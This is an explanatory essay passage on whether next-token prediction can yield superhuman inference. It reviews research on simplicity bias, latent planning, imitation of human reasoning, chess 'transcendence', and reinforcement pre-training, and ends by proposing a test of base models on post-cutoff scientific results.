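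Gwern had expected a network to stop memorising sums and learn how to add. These models did something in between, which was enough to lower their loss on arithmetic without the method taught in school. However, the tests made that method hard to use, because the models had to answer immediately and read a number such as 226 as a single token rather than digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues say that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. The researchers also chose the types of rule themselves, so they may have missed structure that people don't readily recognise.

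Simple rules also tend to come first in training. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to fill in missing words in Wikipedia articles. They tested it on artificial versions of the text, each keeping only relationships among a limited number of words. In the simplest version, each word affects the missing word separately. More complex versions also include the effects of combinations, as when "not" and "bad" together suggest something neither suggests alone. For about the first 20 passes through the training text, the transformer's loss was similar on all the versions. After about 60, the loss had stopped falling on the simpler versions but was still falling on the more complex ones.

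Rende and colleagues report the same order in models that predict the next token. So a critic who examines a network early in training, or a small network at any time, will find mostly simple rules, but that doesn't show the network would stop there with more training. On a dataset the researchers built from four-way relationships, the loss levelled off near the best value possible with pairs, then with triples, before the network learned the full pattern. The pairs and triples reduced the loss on their own, so they gave the network a path to the full pattern. Parities offer no such path, and simple rules may not always lead to a deeper theory in text either.

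### Computing ahead

Language models also behave in ways that don't fit a collection of surface rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described several examples in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Its researchers broke a model's internal activity down into features, which are patterns that tend to represent recognisable things such as a place or a word, and traced how some features activate others.

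In one case, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found that features for Texas became active as an intermediate step. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It had therefore combined two facts rather than relying only on a direct association between Dallas and Austin, and the second step would work for any state that the first step supplied.

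The model also planned ahead when it wrote rhyming verse. Before it began a line, features for words that could end the line were active, and the model wrote the line to lead up to one of them. After a first line ending in "grab it", for instance, features for "rabbit" were active as a possible rhyme. When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a line with a different ending. This bears on Yudkowsky's example of the rap battle, because a network that works out the likely rhyme at the start of a line will also be better at predicting the words that lead up to it.

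These examples are selected from the cases where the method worked. Anthropic's researchers estimate that it gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. The model was a finished assistant rather than a base model, so its planning might come partly from training after pretraining.

Newer work covers more models and finds planning less consistently. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A model that is about to call someone an accountant must write "an" rather than "a" before it writes the noun. The models that managed this had features for "accountant" that caused them to write "an", and the ability grew with model size. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

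Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for planned rhymes in three model families at more than ten sizes. In all three families, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the models' activity at the end of a couplet's first line, and more clearly in larger models. But when they altered this activity, they found that only Gemma-3-27B used it to choose the rhyme, although the other models also held information about the rhyme at that point. Researchers who only read a model's activity could easily mistake such unused information for a plan.

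A network trained to predict one token at a time can still learn to plan ahead. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains that a transformer reuses the results of its earlier computation when it predicts later tokens, so training adjusts the computation at each position to reduce the loss on later tokens as well as on the next one. When the next token is easy to predict, the network can use the spare capacity to prepare for a harder one. For example, on reading "The Eiffel Tower", a model begins to retrieve the tower's location, even though the next word is probably "is".

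The post's author and others trained four models in which later losses couldn't shape earlier computation in this way, and compared them with four ordinary ones. The restriction reduced performance very little in models with 117 million parameters but more in larger ones, up to 1.5 billion. The author calls these experiments preliminary and gives no figures. The results fit Hanna and Ameisen's findings, because in both cases computing ahead matters more in larger models.

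People can easily combine two facts or choose a rhyme in advance, so these results don't show that any model infers something no person could. They do count against the general claim that language models only match surface patterns. Premise 3 seems to hold for some skills but not others in the same model, depending on what reduces the loss and what training can reach through small changes to the network.

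### Copying the steps people write down

A model might also reason well by copying human reasoning, rather than by relying on shallow rules or inventing its own methods. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting it.

His example was a news story. We could ask a model to predict the outcome directly, or we could ask it to predict what a person would write while thinking step by step about what will happen next, and then read off the conclusion. Suppose a court is about to rule on a merger. In the first case, the model immediately gives "approved" a probability, using what it learned from thousands of similar stories. In the second, it writes that the same judge blocked two earlier mergers, that these companies have since offered to sell a division, and so on until it reaches a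 conclusion.

If the second prediction is better, a good part of the model's ability comes from steps it has copied from people. These steps lead the model to correct conclusions for the same reasons they lead people to them. Christiano thought each approach was better in some ways. A model has a lot of unspoken knowledge that people lack about news stories, which helps it predict outcomes directly. But he thought copying human steps was the most useful way to apply models to most economically valuable tasks.

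Whether a model predicts outcomes directly or copies human reasoning affects whether human ability limits it. Training compares direct predictions with what happened rather than with what people expected, so the model can become better than every human forecaster as long as small improvements lower its loss. If the model copies human reasoning instead, training compares each step with what a person wrote. A perfect copy would reproduce people's bad steps along with their good ones and would have no source for a step that nobody has taken.

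Even under such a limit, a model could surpass people, because it can take more steps than a person has time for and can combine a lawyer's steps with an economist's. That may be enough for many discoveries. But the model would not be doing the superhuman inference that Yudkowsky's argument is about, because a person could have taken each step.

Comparing a model's predictions with and without written steps doesn't fully show whether human reasoning helps it. Writing out steps also gives the model extra passes through the network, so its predictions might improve because of the additional computation rather than because the steps are human. Christiano mentioned this himself, and expected that a model close to the optimum would gain nothing from human steps except a tiny amount of extra computation.

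In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, a discussion between LessWrong users habryka and dxu, habryka argued that people's ways of thinking have adapted to their own weaknesses through long experience of what leads them astray. A model that copies these ways of thinking gets no such feedback about its own weaknesses, so it will keep making the same mistakes. For example, a model with a limited memory for text should restate the problem now and then, before the problem drops out of that memory, but a model that copies people will do this only as often as people do. habryka guessed that a few hundred to a thousand examples of reinforcement learning would be enough to teach this habit.

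They also disagreed about what it would mean if a model could follow a person's thoughts through a long, difficult problem. habryka suspected that such a model would have to be solving much harder problems internally, since it makes each prediction in a single pass and continues the person's reasoning almost by accident. If habryka is right, fluent imitation of human reasoning is a sign of much greater ability. dxu thought larger models would just get better at following such reasoning, as GPT-4 was better at it than GPT-3. Neither had evidence to settle the question, and they reached no firm conclusion.

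### Playing better than the players in the data

A model trained only to imitate a group of people can outperform everyone in that group. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict moves in recorded chess games between human players whose ratings, which measure strength from past results, were below a fixed limit. Models trained on players rated up to 1,000 or up to 1,300 reached ratings of around 1,500.

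They did this only when the researchers set them to choose the most probable move almost every time, rather than choosing moves in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose that 40 percent of players find the best move in some position, and the rest are evenly divided among six worse ones. A good predictor gives the best move a probability of 40 percent and each of the others 10 percent. It plays like an average player if it chooses moves in these proportions, finding the best move 40 percent of the time, but it finds the best move every time if it always chooses the most probable one.

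The players make different mistakes but agree on the good moves, so their most common choice is better than a typical player's. The model can make that choice without detecting anything in the position that the players missed. Similarly, when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average guess is better than most of the individual ones.

Training doesn't reward the stronger play, either. In the example, the predictor's expected loss is 1.75 nats, the lowest possible. A model that gave the best move a probability of 94 percent and each of the others 1 percent would have an expected loss of 2.79 nats. The play improves because of how people use the predictions, and even a model that predicted perfectly would need no superhuman inference.

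This method stops working when players make the same mistakes. If half of them take a pawn that is a trap and only 30 percent find the right reply, a model that chooses the most common move will take the pawn every time and do worse than the players do on average. It will also miss a brilliant move that hardly anyone plays. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that averaging helped less because the training data were less varied.

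*Transcendence* therefore refutes the simple claim that an imitator can't be better than the people it imitates. But it doesn't contradict titotal's prediction that a model trained on human games would still lose easily to Stockfish. Averaging can remove scientists' individual errors, for instance, but it can't produce a theory that none of them has considered.

### Reasoning before predicting

In ordinary pretraining, a network predicts each token in a single pass. In *Quiet-STaR* (2024), Zelikman and colleagues instead let a model write some reasoning before each prediction. They found that the reasoning helped most with tokens that were hard to predict.

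In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), Dong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason about the next token in competition mathematics problems and their solutions. At each chosen point in the text, the model wrote several lines of reasoning, each ending in a guess, and received a reward when a guess matched the real continuation. Nobody had to label the data, because the right answers were already in the text.

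Dong and colleagues began with a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason about problems. On the hardest group of tokens, it was right about 20 percent of the time when it predicted directly. After the new training, it was right about 24 percent of the time when it reasoned first. On the easiest group, accuracy rose from about 42 to 45 percent. The original model got almost nothing right when it was asked to reason before guessing, so it had to learn how to reason about this task.

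These figures measure accuracy, not loss. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh et al., 2025) used a reward closer to the loss. It rewarded a piece of reasoning according to how much the reasoning raised the model's log probability for the real next token, which is the number of nats the reasoning saves.

Any loss removed this way must have been excess loss, because the reasoning adds no information about what the writer wrote next. Predicting in a single pass therefore leaves some excess loss that the same network could remove with more time for each token.

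This supports premise 2, because it is direct evidence that models predicting in one pass are some way from the optimum on hard tokens. But it also weakens the case that this gap is permanent. *LLMs and computation complexity* based its argument on the fixed amount of computation per token, and a model that reasons before it predicts escapes that limit. For example, a model could write out a long division before predicting the second prime on one of Yudkowsky's lists.

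Reinforcement learning wouldn't help much with the first prime, because a reward for correct guesses can only strengthen reasoning that sometimes improves those guesses. It therefore needs partial credit as much as ordinary pretraining does. A model can get partial credit for predicting the results of experiments, so reasoning gives it another way to make progress there.

Reasoning before predicting also takes much more computation, because the model may write hundreds of tokens to predict one. Dong and colleagues dealt with this by skipping tokens that were easy for a smaller model to predict. Developers who did the same could focus their computation on the rare, hard tokens that, according to premise 4, training neglects.

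### Why today's systems don't settle the question

The leading systems of 2026 are pretrained on text, then trained extensively with reinforcement learning, and they reason at length before they answer. If such a system proves a theorem that mathematicians could not, there are at least three possible explanations. Pretraining may have given it an insight that no person had. It may have found new methods during reinforcement learning, where a program could check its answers. Or it may have taken ordinary human steps, but many more of them than any mathematician has time for. Only the first explanation would show that predicting human text produces superhuman inference.

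In their conversation, dxu argued that if developers can bring out an ability by training a base model further, it is fair to say that the base model already had it. That standard makes sense for judging how dangerous a base model could become, but it is too generous for judging what the model learned in pretraining, unless the further training was brief. If a thousand examples are enough, as habryka guessed for restating a problem, the model probably already had most of what it needed. But if the model needed millions of attempts with checked answers, it may have learned the ability from those attempts.

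The failures of today's systems are equally hard to interpret. The systems that did badly on Vafa and colleagues' force problems had also gone through reinforcement learning, so we can't attribute their failures to pretraining alone. Krishnan thinks reasoning helps models correct patterns they have learned wrongly, but that the same problem arises with the reasoning itself, because they have to learn that from data too. He may be right, but a system that reasons badly might still have a base model that predicts experiments well in a single pass.

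Even base models are no longer a clean test of what a model learns from predicting human text. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that a growing share of training text is written or influenced by language models. Some of that text may contain reasoning that a system learned through reinforcement learning. A new base model that surpasses people at some task may therefore have learned the task from text written by another model.

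A better test would use a base model trained only on text from before language models were in wide use. Researchers could show it the introductions and methods of papers published after its training text ends, have it predict the results in a single pass, and compare its predictions with those of experts who had read the same pages. If the model was more accurate than every expert and than the average of their predictions, neither copied reasoning nor errors cancelling out would easily explain its accuracy.
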